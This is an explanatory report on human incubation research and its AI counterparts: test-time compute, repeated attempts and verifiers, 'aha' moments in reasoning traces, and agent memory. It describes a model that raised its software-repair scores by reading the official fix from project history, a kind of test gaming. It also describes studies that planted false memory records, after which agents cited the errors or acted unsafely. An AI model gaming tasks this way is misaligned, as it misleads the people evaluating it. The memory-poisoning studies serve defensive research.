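# Slow Incubation and Extended Deliberation in AI: Forecasting and Monitoring Research Ability

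## What is incubation, and what would count as it in an AI system?

Incubation is progress on a problem while the solver has set it aside. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century, first through the recollections of mathematicians and scientists and later through experiments. It now matters for AI because developers let systems work on a single problem for hours or days, keep notes between sessions, and process stored material in between. If such a system can reach ideas after long or interrupted work that it would never reach in a short test, then short tests understate what it can do. Whether this counts as incubation depends on what incubation is in people, which psychologists still dispute, and on which parts of it a computer program could have.

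The best-known description of incubation comes from *L'Invention Mathématique*, an early twentieth-century essay in which the French mathematician Henri Poincaré told how he had discovered the functions he named Fuchsian. For fifteen days he spent an hour or two a day trying to prove that no such functions could exist, without success. One evening he drank black coffee and could not sleep, and by morning he had established that a class of them did exist. Some time later he left Caen on a geological excursion and forgot his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of it, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home. A related idea came to him on a walk by the sea, after he had given up in disgust on some questions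 in arithmetic, and he thought of the way past a last obstacle while he was in the street during his military service.

Poincaré considered whether rest had simply refreshed his mind, but thought unconscious work more probable. He proposed that the unconscious blindly forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of elegance reach awareness. He thought days of deliberate effort had to come first, to set the right ideas in motion. Deliberate work also had to follow, to check the ideas, because the feeling of certainty was sometimes false, especially with ideas that came to him half asleep in bed. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one exceptional man's memory of breaks that ended well, with no count of the breaks after which nothing came.

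Gilhooly notes in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (2016) that Poincaré never used the word "incubation" for these episodes. The term comes from Graham Wallas's *The Art of Thought* (1926), which divides creative work into four successive stages. In preparation, the solver investigates the problem from every side. In incubation, the solver does not consciously think about it. In illumination, the "happy idea" appears, and in verification, the solver tests it. Wallas's scheme leaves open what, if anything, happens during incubation.

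### The standard experiment

*Don't Wait to Incubate* (Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual laboratory test. One group works on a problem for a fixed time, switches to an unrelated task, then returns to the problem. A control group spends the same total time on the problem without a break. If the interrupted group does better, the break helped. Some experimenters use insight problems, which have a single solution that the solver can reach only by seeing the problem differently. Others use divergent tasks, in which people come up with as many new ideas as possible, such as unusual uses for a brick.

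Early studies of incubation had inconsistent results. *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1989) reviewed 17 studies, 11 of which found that a break helped in at least some conditions. Laboratories often failed to reproduce each other's findings, and a control group that does poorly can make a break look more effective than it is. In 1969 Dreistadt asked people to divide an L-shaped farm into four parts of the same size and shape. Among those who took a break and could see pictures that hinted at the answer, 70% succeeded, compared with 10% of the control group. When Olton and Johnson repeated the experiment in 1976, more than half of their control group solved the puzzle, and no kind of break improved on that.

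The timing of a break also seems to matter. In 1971 experiments, Silveira gave people 35 minutes to work on a puzzle about joining four short chains cheaply. Breaks came after 3 or 13 minutes of work and lasted either half an hour or three and a half hours. Only the people who took the longer break after 13 minutes did better than the control group. Silveira got the same result in a second experiment, but Olton could not reproduce it.

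Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 incubation studies in a meta-analysis and found a modest positive average effect, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Divergent tasks benefited more than insight problems. Longer preparation made the effect larger, and mentally demanding work during the break made it smaller. For verbal insight problems, an easy task during the break helped more than rest, which surprised Sio and Ormerod.

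A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found an effect of roughly the same size. It drew 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and calculated a mean d of 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). An effect of that size would put the average person who took a break ahead of about 65% of those who did not. The effect varied with the kind of cue people received (misleading, helpful or irrelevant) but not with the mental load of the break, and this second result differs from the 2009 analysis. Kaplan and Davidson had already pointed out that null results tend to stay unpublished, which would inflate both averages.

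The benefit of easy tasks looks like the shakiest of these findings. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by distraction*, reported that an undemanding task, which lets the mind wander, improved later performance more than a demanding task, rest or no break. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, looked for this effect in two studies with 443 people and found no evidence of it. The replication was not exact, since participants in the first study went straight from the instructions to the filler task without first working on the problem. But two other teams had also found no link between mind wandering and the quality of later ideas. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, again saw no effect of mind wandering on divergent thinking in 85 people, though participants listed more ideas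 after a 15-minute break than before it. Every participant took the break, so the gain could just as well have come from a second attempt.

Nearly all of this evidence covers periods of minutes. Most of the tasks that Kaplan and Davidson reviewed took less than an hour, so we can learn little from the experiments about incubation over days or weeks, as in Poincaré's story.

### Why a break might help

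Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate at once. Poincaré himself believed in unconscious work, in which the mind keeps working on the problem outside awareness. In the 1960s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed another explanation, based on forgetting. During the break, the solver forgets failed approaches but remembers useful facts from the first attempt, and can then look at the problem afresh.

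A break can also supply a chance cue. In a 1964 experiment by Mednick and colleagues, people looked for one word that goes with three others, such as "party" for "surprise", "line" and "birthday". Some of the answers they missed then appeared as solutions to a set of analogies that seemed unrelated. People later solved more of the word problems whose answers had appeared, though none reported noticing the connection.

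The least mysterious possible explanation of incubation is that people keep working on the problem consciously, on and off, and forget that they did. J. E. Teeple, a scientist who answered a questionnaire on creative thinking in 1931, described having a "revelation" while reading a detective story in a railway sleeping car. Teeple worked out the time and realised that the book had been open at the same page for nearly three-quarters of an hour.

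These accounts lead to different predictions, most of which Gilhooly and colleagues set out:

| Explanation | Would a break help before any work on the problem? | What should the activity during the break do? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | Yes | A task that uses the same mental resources as the problem should weaken the benefit |
| Forgetting a wrong approach | No, because no wrong approach has formed yet | A task similar to the problem should speed up forgetting and strengthen the benefit |
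| Noticing a chance cue | Only if the break contains something relevant | Relevant material should help, and unrelated material should not |
| Intermittent conscious work | Yes | People should do worse at the break task, because their attention keeps leaving it |

To separate these explanations, Gilhooly and colleagues asked 184 students for new uses for a brick. Some took a four-minute break after five minutes of work, some took it right after the instructions, and a control group took none. Everyone spent seven minutes on the brick. The students spent the break solving anagrams or mentally rotating shapes. Both breaks raised the number of uses and the number that students marked as new to them, and the immediate break helped more than the delayed one. Forgetting cannot explain that result, since the students had hardly had time to form a wrong idea. Those who took breaks also did no worse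 at the anagrams and rotations than the control group, which counts against hidden conscious work. But unconscious work failed a test too, because anagrams should have interfered with a verbal problem more than rotations did, and the choice of task made no difference. Gilhooly and colleagues suggest that thinking about a brick may use images as well as words, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the data.

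Gilhooly favours unconscious work as the explanation because of such experiments, several of which came from his own laboratory. The case for forgetting comes from experiments that deliberately plant a wrong idea. *Incubation benefits only after people have been misdirected* (Vul and Pashler, 2007) found that a break helped only people who had first been misled. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) tied misleading clues to the setting in which people first met a problem, then retested them in either that setting or a new one. Incubation was greater in the new setting. The two sets of results need not conflict, because a person stuck on a puzzle with a misleading clue mainly needs to forget the clue, while a person listing uses for a brick has no wrong idea to forget.

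Even defenders of unconscious work now mean something more modest by it than Poincaré's account might suggest. Gilhooly and colleagues think it consists of spreading activation, in which one idea makes related ideas easier to recall. They doubt that anyone could multiply 364 by 279 without awareness, because each step needs intermediate results that a person holds consciously in mind. Kaplan and Davidson, who are more sceptical of unconscious work, reach a similar view. They hold that step-by-step problem solving is entirely conscious, and that only the fading and priming of memories happen outside awareness. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, a more recent paper on insight problems, argues instead for a covert search that is analytic and goal-oriented, which would mean that much more than loose association happens during a break.

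### What happens when a language model waits

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the user's request, any documents and the model's own output. The model's predictions also depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it on large amounts of writing. Most developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by running code and reading the result. The software around the model is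 its scaffold, which provides tools and memory, calls the model repeatedly and divides up the work.

The model does nothing between calls. It gives an answer y with probability p(y | c, θ), where c is its context and θ is its weights. An idle break of an hour changes neither, so it doesn't change the chance of a correct answer.

Waiting can easily seem to help a model, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. If it fails, waits a week and starts again from the same context, it has a 20% chance of succeeding, the same as if it had tried again immediately, but an observer may credit the wait for a success. Kaplan and Davidson raised this worry about human anecdotes, since a bad day followed by an ordinary one looks just like incubation.

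The 20% can rise only if something changes. The system can spend more computation, by reasoning at greater length or by making more attempts. Its memory can change, either in the weights or in stored notes that the scaffold later puts into the context. It can start again in a context without the failed attempt. Or it can receive new input, such as a document, a test result or a remark from a user. Each of the human explanations roughly corresponds to one of these changes.

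Intermittent conscious work is the easiest to translate to AI. For a machine, it is more computation on the same problem, spread over several sessions. Psychologists have to infer hidden work from anagram scores, but engineers can use a scaffold to log every call to the model.

The AI counterpart of unconscious work is also more computation, run in background processes that the user does not see, but here the likeness is weaker. Whatever work the brain does on a problem during a break, it seems to do by association and without slowing down the person's other task. A background call to a language model is the same operation as any other call and uses as much computation. Proposals to let models "daydream", by combining stored ideas when nobody has asked them anything, are closer to Poincaré's account, but they need a substitute for his sense of elegance to select the few combinations worth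 keeping.

For a model, starting with a fresh context corresponds to forgetting a wrong approach. The nearest human parallel is Smith and Beda's change of setting. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may behave as if fixated because they predict each token from the preceding context, so an early idea keeps influencing what follows. Clearing the context removes that influence at once, and the length of the break then makes no difference. In people, the length appears to matter. Fulgosi and Guilford found that a 20-minute break worked better than a 10-minute one, and in a later experiment that 30 minutes worked better than 60.

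Clearing a model's context also differs from human forgetting in what it removes. On Simon's account, human forgetting spares the useful lessons of the first attempt. Clearing the context removes those lessons along with the mistakes, unless the scaffold carries over some notes, which a person or a program must select. Part of the fixation is also in the weights, which clearing the context doesn't change. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of idea generation, found that models repeatedly converged on familiar solutions. Asking them for wild or unconventional ideas produced consistent but moderate gains in novelty, and their output was still repetitive. A model that starts again with the same weights is therefore likely to return to the same ideas.

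In the same study, surprising keywords in the prompt partly reduced the models' fixation. This is a small example of the chance cue, which for a machine is new input. The people in the Mednick experiment kept their unsolved items in memory while they worked on something else, and they connected the answer to the question without anyone's help. A model, by contrast, can't notice that a paper it reads in one session helps with a problem it failed at in another, unless its memory or scaffold brings the two into one context.

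Changed memory in an AI system does not match any single explanation of human incubation. Editing the notes from a failed attempt can imitate selective forgetting, and sleep-like consolidation, which reworks stored experience between sessions, may also bring related ideas together. Some of the earliest writers on incubation attributed it to recovery from fatigue, but that explanation does not apply here because use does not wear down a model's weights.

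A working definition, modelled on the laboratory one, is that an AI system shows incubation if it works on a problem, sets it aside, and afterwards does better than it would have done with the same total computation and no interruption. The total includes any computation spent on the problem during the gap. Dreistadt applied a similar rule to people by counting the break as part of the time allowed, which is a stricter test than most psychologists use. If background calls simply keep working on the problem, the system is engaged in extended deliberation, which means spending far more computation or time on one problem than a normal reply takes. That may well be the more valuable ability, but it isn't incubation, because the interruption didn't improve the result.

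Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Restarting immediately in a fresh context involves no real time away from the problem, but it still qualifies if it works better than continuing in the old context with the same compute, since the benefit then comes from the interruption itself. Work on other jobs is harder to account for. While repairing someone's software, an agent might find the idea it needed for an old problem without using any extra compute, much as the students worked on anagrams during their break. The fair comparison is with an agent that does the same repairs but finishes its work on the problem first.

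## What does a model gain by thinking longer about one problem?

To tell whether an interruption helped a system, we need to know what the same computation would have achieved without one. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides it into serial and parallel computation, based on whether later work depends on earlier work. In serial computation, the model writes one long chain of reasoning in which each step can use the steps before it. In parallel computation, the model makes many separate attempts, and a program, a person or the model itself then chooses one. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), long chains suit problems where a model can improve a solution step by step, and repeated attempts suit problems where it can produce varied complete answers and compare them.

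### How models learn to write long chains

In 2022, researchers found that models did better at arithmetic and logic if they wrote out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. At first, users had to prompt models to write the steps. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length unprompted.

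*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a training run at ByteDance. The model wrote several programs for each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems, and a grader tested every program. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each program's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem. The chains of thought grew longer even though the reward did not favour length, presumably because the model's programs passed more often when it tested special cases and corrected mistakes.

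As training went on, accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the average chain length doubled. Training was also improving the model in other ways, so we can't infer from this trend how much a finished model gains by writing more. In the basic version of the run, accuracy levelled off at about 33% with chains of some 70,000 tokens. When the team first trained the model to judge whether a given solution was correct, accuracy reached about 38% at a similar length. Going much further would have taken too much computation, which grows with the square of the length. At 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took about four hours on 256 A100 chips.

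### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it rises to about 95%. Someone who tried the problem ten times would see a success only about 1% of the time, and might well conclude that the model could not solve it.

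The formula gives the chance that at least one of the thousand answers is correct, but using that answer requires a way to find it. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a software test, a model or a person. Without one, picking an answer at random brings the chance of success back down to 0.1%. A majority vote is no better here, because the right answer will probably appear only once or twice while some wrong answer appears far more often. Even a verifier that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones will pass about ten wrong answers for each right one. The need for an accurate verifier is partly why mathematics with computer-checked proofs suits very large numbers of attempts, as in OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem.

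In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) separately measured the chance of generating a correct candidate and the chance of submitting it once it exists. The success rate is the product of the two. On 100 programming tasks, the open model GLM-5 solved 66 with a single attempt. Given three attempts, it produced a correct program for 88, but when it then had to choose among its programs, it submitted a correct one for only 55. In most of the tasks where it failed to submit a correct program it had generated, it returned no usable choice. A rule that picked the program passing the most public example tests submitted a correct one for 87. The extra computation therefore lowered the measured score or raised it substantially, depending on how the scaffold picked the answer.

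The assumption of independence causes a separate problem, because attempts from the same model share its weights and therefore its blind spots. If half of a set of problems are beyond the model and it solves each of the others with probability 0.002 per attempt, the average p is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts will solve about 43% of the set instead of 63%. Zhang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Their model solved about 38% of 456 hard contest problems on one attempt. If it had a 38% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts would solve 99% of them. But 256 attempts solved only about 73%, leaving roughly a quarter unsolved. More attempts might eventually solve some of these, but we can't work out how many from the average.

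Training can reduce the number of problems that a model fails to solve even after many tries. Before the reinforcement learning, the same model solved slightly under 60% of the problems with 256 attempts. Earlier work on mathematics had suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough tries. This result counts against that view, at least for programming and up to 256 tries.

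### Continuing or starting again

The same experiment bears on incubation because using feedback on a failed attempt raised accuracy more than starting afresh. In the serial version, the model wrote a program, judged it eight times, and used one of the negative judgments to write a better program, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs from scratch and kept the one with the most favourable judgments. Both versions started from about 34% accuracy at 60,000 tokens per problem. At 160,000 tokens, the serial version had reached 49% and the parallel version 45%.

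The serial version then levelled off at about 55% accuracy, after about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 threads in parallel raised accuracy to about 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens. That fits the idea that a single thread gets stuck and that fresh starts help. But the team never ran a single thread beyond 16 rounds, so we don't know what accuracy one thread would have reached with 7.6 million tokens. The verifier also limited accuracy. In a related test with eight threads and no revision, the model used its own judgment to pick a program and chose a correct one for about 48% of problems, while a perfect judge would have found one for 54%.

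### Returns to effort in current models

Most developers now let users set a reasoning effort level, which changes how much a model writes before it answers or acts. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work with company data, and *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests agents on spatial tasks. Each ran the same models at several effort levels.

| Model | Test | Low | Medium | High | Highest setting above high |
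|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Argo-Bench | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Argo-Bench | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Argo-Bench | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Argo-Bench | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mine Odyssey | 35.0 | 39.4 | 44.5 | 50.6 |

The Claude models gained at every step, and so did OpenAI's GPT-6 models on Argo-Bench, but the gains per token shrank. For Opus 5 on Mine Odyssey, going from low to medium added about 1.6 points for every extra 10,000 tokens, and going from high to the maximum added about 0.6. Qwen 3.8 Max declined because it has a shorter context window than the other models on Argo-Bench, and longer reasoning fills the window sooner. All 65 runs that exhausted their context window were Qwen's.

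Models have little left to gain from thinking longer on easier material. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to pick the meaning a word had in a sentence. More effort raised the small GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but it raised GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6% and did not raise Grok 4.3's.

A strong model may also need very little reasoning to match a weaker one that reasons at length. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests agents on scientific judgment in experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the default performance of OpenAI's Astra only at Opus's two highest settings, where it wrote a median of 47,000 to 76,000 tokens per task, 14 to 23 times as many as Astra. Two smaller Claude models never reached that level. Most of Opus's improvement came between the high and extra-high settings, as its output grew from about 5,000 tokens to 47,000.

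Cheap models given extra compute hit the same limit. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that a small model with well-allocated test-time compute could match a much larger one on mathematics problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Yang and colleagues tried this with 2026 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 46 to 52 correct answers out of 60 when it made three attempts and chose among them. Opus 5.5 got 57 on a single attempt and cost less at full prices, about 10 cents per problem compared with 18 for DeepSeek.

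A model sometimes fails tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort levels for eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* On 89 command-line tasks, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort gained five tasks but lost eight, so the total fell from 76 to 73. The losses are most likely due to chance rather than too much thinking. The team ran each task only once per level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. If there is a reliable way to check for failure, a system can keep its early successes by starting at the lowest effort and moving up only when it fails. In the same experiments, this did at least as well as always using the top level.

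Some of the gains from higher effort may come from finding existing answers rather than from better reasoning. In a set of software-repair tasks, the project's history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and in 75% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

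Thinking longer helps agents that act in the world less reliably than it helps models that answer questions. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't try again from the same starting point, as a model can after writing a bad proof. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress every two steps during tasks in simulated phone apps, its successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. Their other agent results are harder to interpret. In one agent set-up with MiniMax M2.5, 159 of 160 runs broke down at some stage, often before the agent had done anything, so the result shows a poor fit between the model and its scaffold and can't be used to judge the value of planning.

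### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. One task was to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code added to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then returned to the distraction. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and its accuracy with the code distraction rose with longer reasoning when the team set its effort level.

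The team varied reasoning length in two ways: they told the model how much to reason, or they let it answer five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since an answer may be long because it has already gone wrong. DeepSeek R1's largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, appeared only with this method. On logic puzzles, the two methods gave opposite results for Opus 4, which did better when told to think longer but worse in its naturally longer answers. Its counting failures appeared with both methods, which makes them better evidence. However, the team designed these tasks to show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, and standard arithmetic tests did not show this effect.

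Accuracy on ordinary tests tends to level off as a model thinks longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning in two open models with 32 billion parameters. If a model began to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and if it reached its limit, the software made it answer. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem.

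Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 8,000 tokens on, the model changed its answer from right to wrong 61 times and from wrong to right 43 times. On 60 problems, those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but the reported accuracy rose by one point. The accuracy curve seems more reliable than these counts, and it mainly shows that thinking longer eventually stops helping. The gains end after about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones.

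*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning also did not reliably help with questions of fact. Without a search tool, a model can't deduce a date that isn't stored in its weights, however long it reasons.

### Do long chains contain moments of insight?

Reports of "aha" moments in reasoning models suggested that long chains of reasoning might be more than patient calculation. In the best-known example, a model stops, writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", and then finds the right answer. Others doubted that such chains could produce the kind of idea that comes to people while they wash the dishes. *System 3 thinking*, an early 2025 post on the blog Educating Silicon, predicted large gains from longer reasoning but was sceptical that it would produce such ideas. It suggested that changing a model's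 weights during use would be a more natural counterpart to the human process.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on more than a million reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. They trained two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, saving copies along the way. The smallest model worked on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a car. The two larger ones did only mathematics. Each copy attempted every problem eight times at each of several settings of randomness.

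A trace counted as a shift only if it contained a phrase from a list of cues, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o, acting as judge, then found a real change of plan, such as a switch to a different method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of six volunteers 90% of the time, though the volunteers often disagreed among themselves. This method misses any change of approach that isn't signaled in the text.

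Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because shifts were most common in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. In crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often, 20.1% to 9.6%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis compared attempts at the same clue. After the same adjustment in mathematics, traces with a shift were still about 8 percentage points less accurate. Shifts were no more useful later in training or when the model was uncertain.

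Under a stricter definition, a shift counted as an "aha" moment only if earlier versions of the model had nearly always failed at the problem and rarely shifted, and if attempts with a shift now did better than attempts in general. Just 1.79% of samples met this definition. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are a symptom of unstable reasoning and not a means of self-correction. It is plausible that shifts are a symptom of instability, but the data can't settle whether they help the model correct itself. A model is more likely to change its plan when the plan is failing, and nobody knows how those attempts would have ended without the change.

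They then queried the models again after a first answer, adding a line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a slightly larger set of mathematics runs, accuracy rose 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 points in the rest. They applied the prompt to every problem and sorted the results by uncertainty afterwards, so they did not use uncertainty to decide when to prompt the model.

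It is unclear how much of this is due to reconsidering. The second pass gave the model more tokens, and the study did not include a second pass with a neutral prompt for comparison. The uncertain answers also started with lower accuracy, which left more room to improve. In mathematics, a regression that controlled for the first answer found no significant link between uncertainty and a correct second answer, although a smaller test with three other wordings did find one. When made to reconsider, the larger Qwen model gained 5.97 points but Llama lost 4.19, so the paper's description of the gains as reliable is too strong.

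These results carry over only partly to current systems. The mathematics prompt allowed at most 750 tokens, which is hardly enough to abandon one method and complete another. Opus 5.5 wrote a median of 47,000 tokens on SciResearch-Eval at extra-high effort. The study did include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found no consistent benefit from shifts there either, but its figures for how often R1 shifted in mathematics conflict, with at most 0.25% of traces in the main text and about 5% in the tables. Useful shifts may well be rare only in small models with short answers. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the count on the leading closed models because their developers don't show users the full reasoning.

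The need for a good verifier still applies to today's strongest models, because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated attempts and not from model size. The warning against reading "Wait" as a sign of insight also still applies. But the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found near 12,000 tokens doesn't show where today's strongest models stop improving, since Opus 5.5 made most of its gains on SciResearch-Eval beyond 5,000 tokens and was still producing useful text at 47,000.

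## How can a system keep and rework what it has learned between sessions?

A model that reasons for long enough fills its context window, as Qwen 3.8 Max sometimes did on Argo-Bench. Larger windows help only up to a point, because long contexts are slow and expensive to run. Most language models are transformers, which store a pair of vectors for every token they have processed (the key-value cache) and read the whole cache each time they produce a new token. When a session ends, the system normally discards the cache, and the weights are unchanged.

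*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument. A project that lasts for days therefore depends on what the system stores outside the current context, which can be a summary, a set of files, a database or a change to the weights.

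### Summaries and notes

The simplest method is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a version in which the scaffold prompts the model for a summary when the remaining space falls below a threshold. The scaffold then starts a new context with that summary and an exact copy of the last few steps. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now routinely compact well before the window is full, because models get worse as their context grows.

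Compaction loses whatever the model leaves out of its summary. Each later compaction also summarises the previous summary, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, so the losses accumulate. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of surviving twenty. A good model keeps important facts more reliably than that, but it has to predict which facts will matter later.

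A summary can also contain a conclusion that the model never established. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each new entry and deleting it if neither the environment's output nor earlier memory supports it. This should keep out new unsupported conclusions, but an error already in memory would count as support.

An agent can also keep notes in files that persist between sessions. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude Opus 4.6 spend several days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One file held the plan and the rules. Another served as lab notes, with the current status, completed tasks, accuracy figures, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Without the list of failures, later sessions would have repeated them. Such notes leave out most of the work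 on a failed approach but keep the lesson, much as Simon thought people do during a break. They also let a developer relaunch an agent in the same workspace.

In a later session, an agent sees a note without the work that produced it, so it has little reason to doubt a wrong one. *StateWise* (2026) changed only one memory record in each of 150 test cases. One wrong record substantially impaired the agent's work and led to unsafe actions. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. Correct notes can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) stored an agent's earlier experience in the conversation, in a memory file, as retrieved entries and as a reusable script. In all four forms, outdated experience helped much less than valid experience.

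### Databases and weights

When notes outgrow the context, the scaffold can put them in a database and retrieve the entries that best match the current request. All the notes stay in storage, but the model works only with those the search returns. A search for similar text will probably miss a paper from a distant field that contains the needed idea, so retrieval is a poor source of the chance cues that helped people in Mednick's experiment.

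Retrieval often saves computation without improving the answers. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested several memory systems on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The best system scored 65.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the same model scored 66.6% with the whole history in its context. Comparisons between studies are unreliable, since *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) found that the reported score for a single system can be 58%, 66% or 92%, depending on the source.

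Errors in a database tend to last. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory, and 80% of them remained at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the corrupted record in 97% of its wrong answers. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. Errors can also arise without tampering. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked memories through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about when an event had happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. In research, such errors could lead a system to treat a conjecture as an established result.

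The remaining option is to train the model on what it has just done. The knowledge then takes up no room in the context, and the model might connect it with everything else it has learned. But training on new material can badly damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A false fact in the weights is also much harder to find and remove than one written in a file.

Behrouz and colleagues try to avoid catastrophic forgetting with a two-stage "sleep" phase. In the first stage, the model activates new parameters in a slow-changing part of the network and trains them to reproduce knowledge from a fast-changing part, while the older slow parameters stay stable. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and trains on it with reinforcement learning.

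### "Language Models Need Sleep"

Another 2026 paper had the same title until its authors renamed it. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use hybrid models that have two kinds of memory. Their attention layers have an ordinary key-value cache. Their state-space layers instead have a matrix S of fixed size, whose entries are "fast weights" because they change as the model reads, while the ordinary weights stay fixed. In the smaller models, the matrix changes by the gated delta rule:

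S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the key and value vectors for token t. The first term partly erases what the matrix held under that key, and the second writes the new value there. The model learns to set α_t, which controls how much of the old memory is kept, and β_t, which controls how strongly the new value is written.

The cycle has four steps:

1. The model reads text until its window is full.
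2. It "sleeps" by making N passes over that text. Each pass starts from the output of the one before and updates the fast weights again.
3. It clears the key-value cache, so only the fast weights carry information about the text.
4. It reads the next window or answers, using a single pass for each new token.

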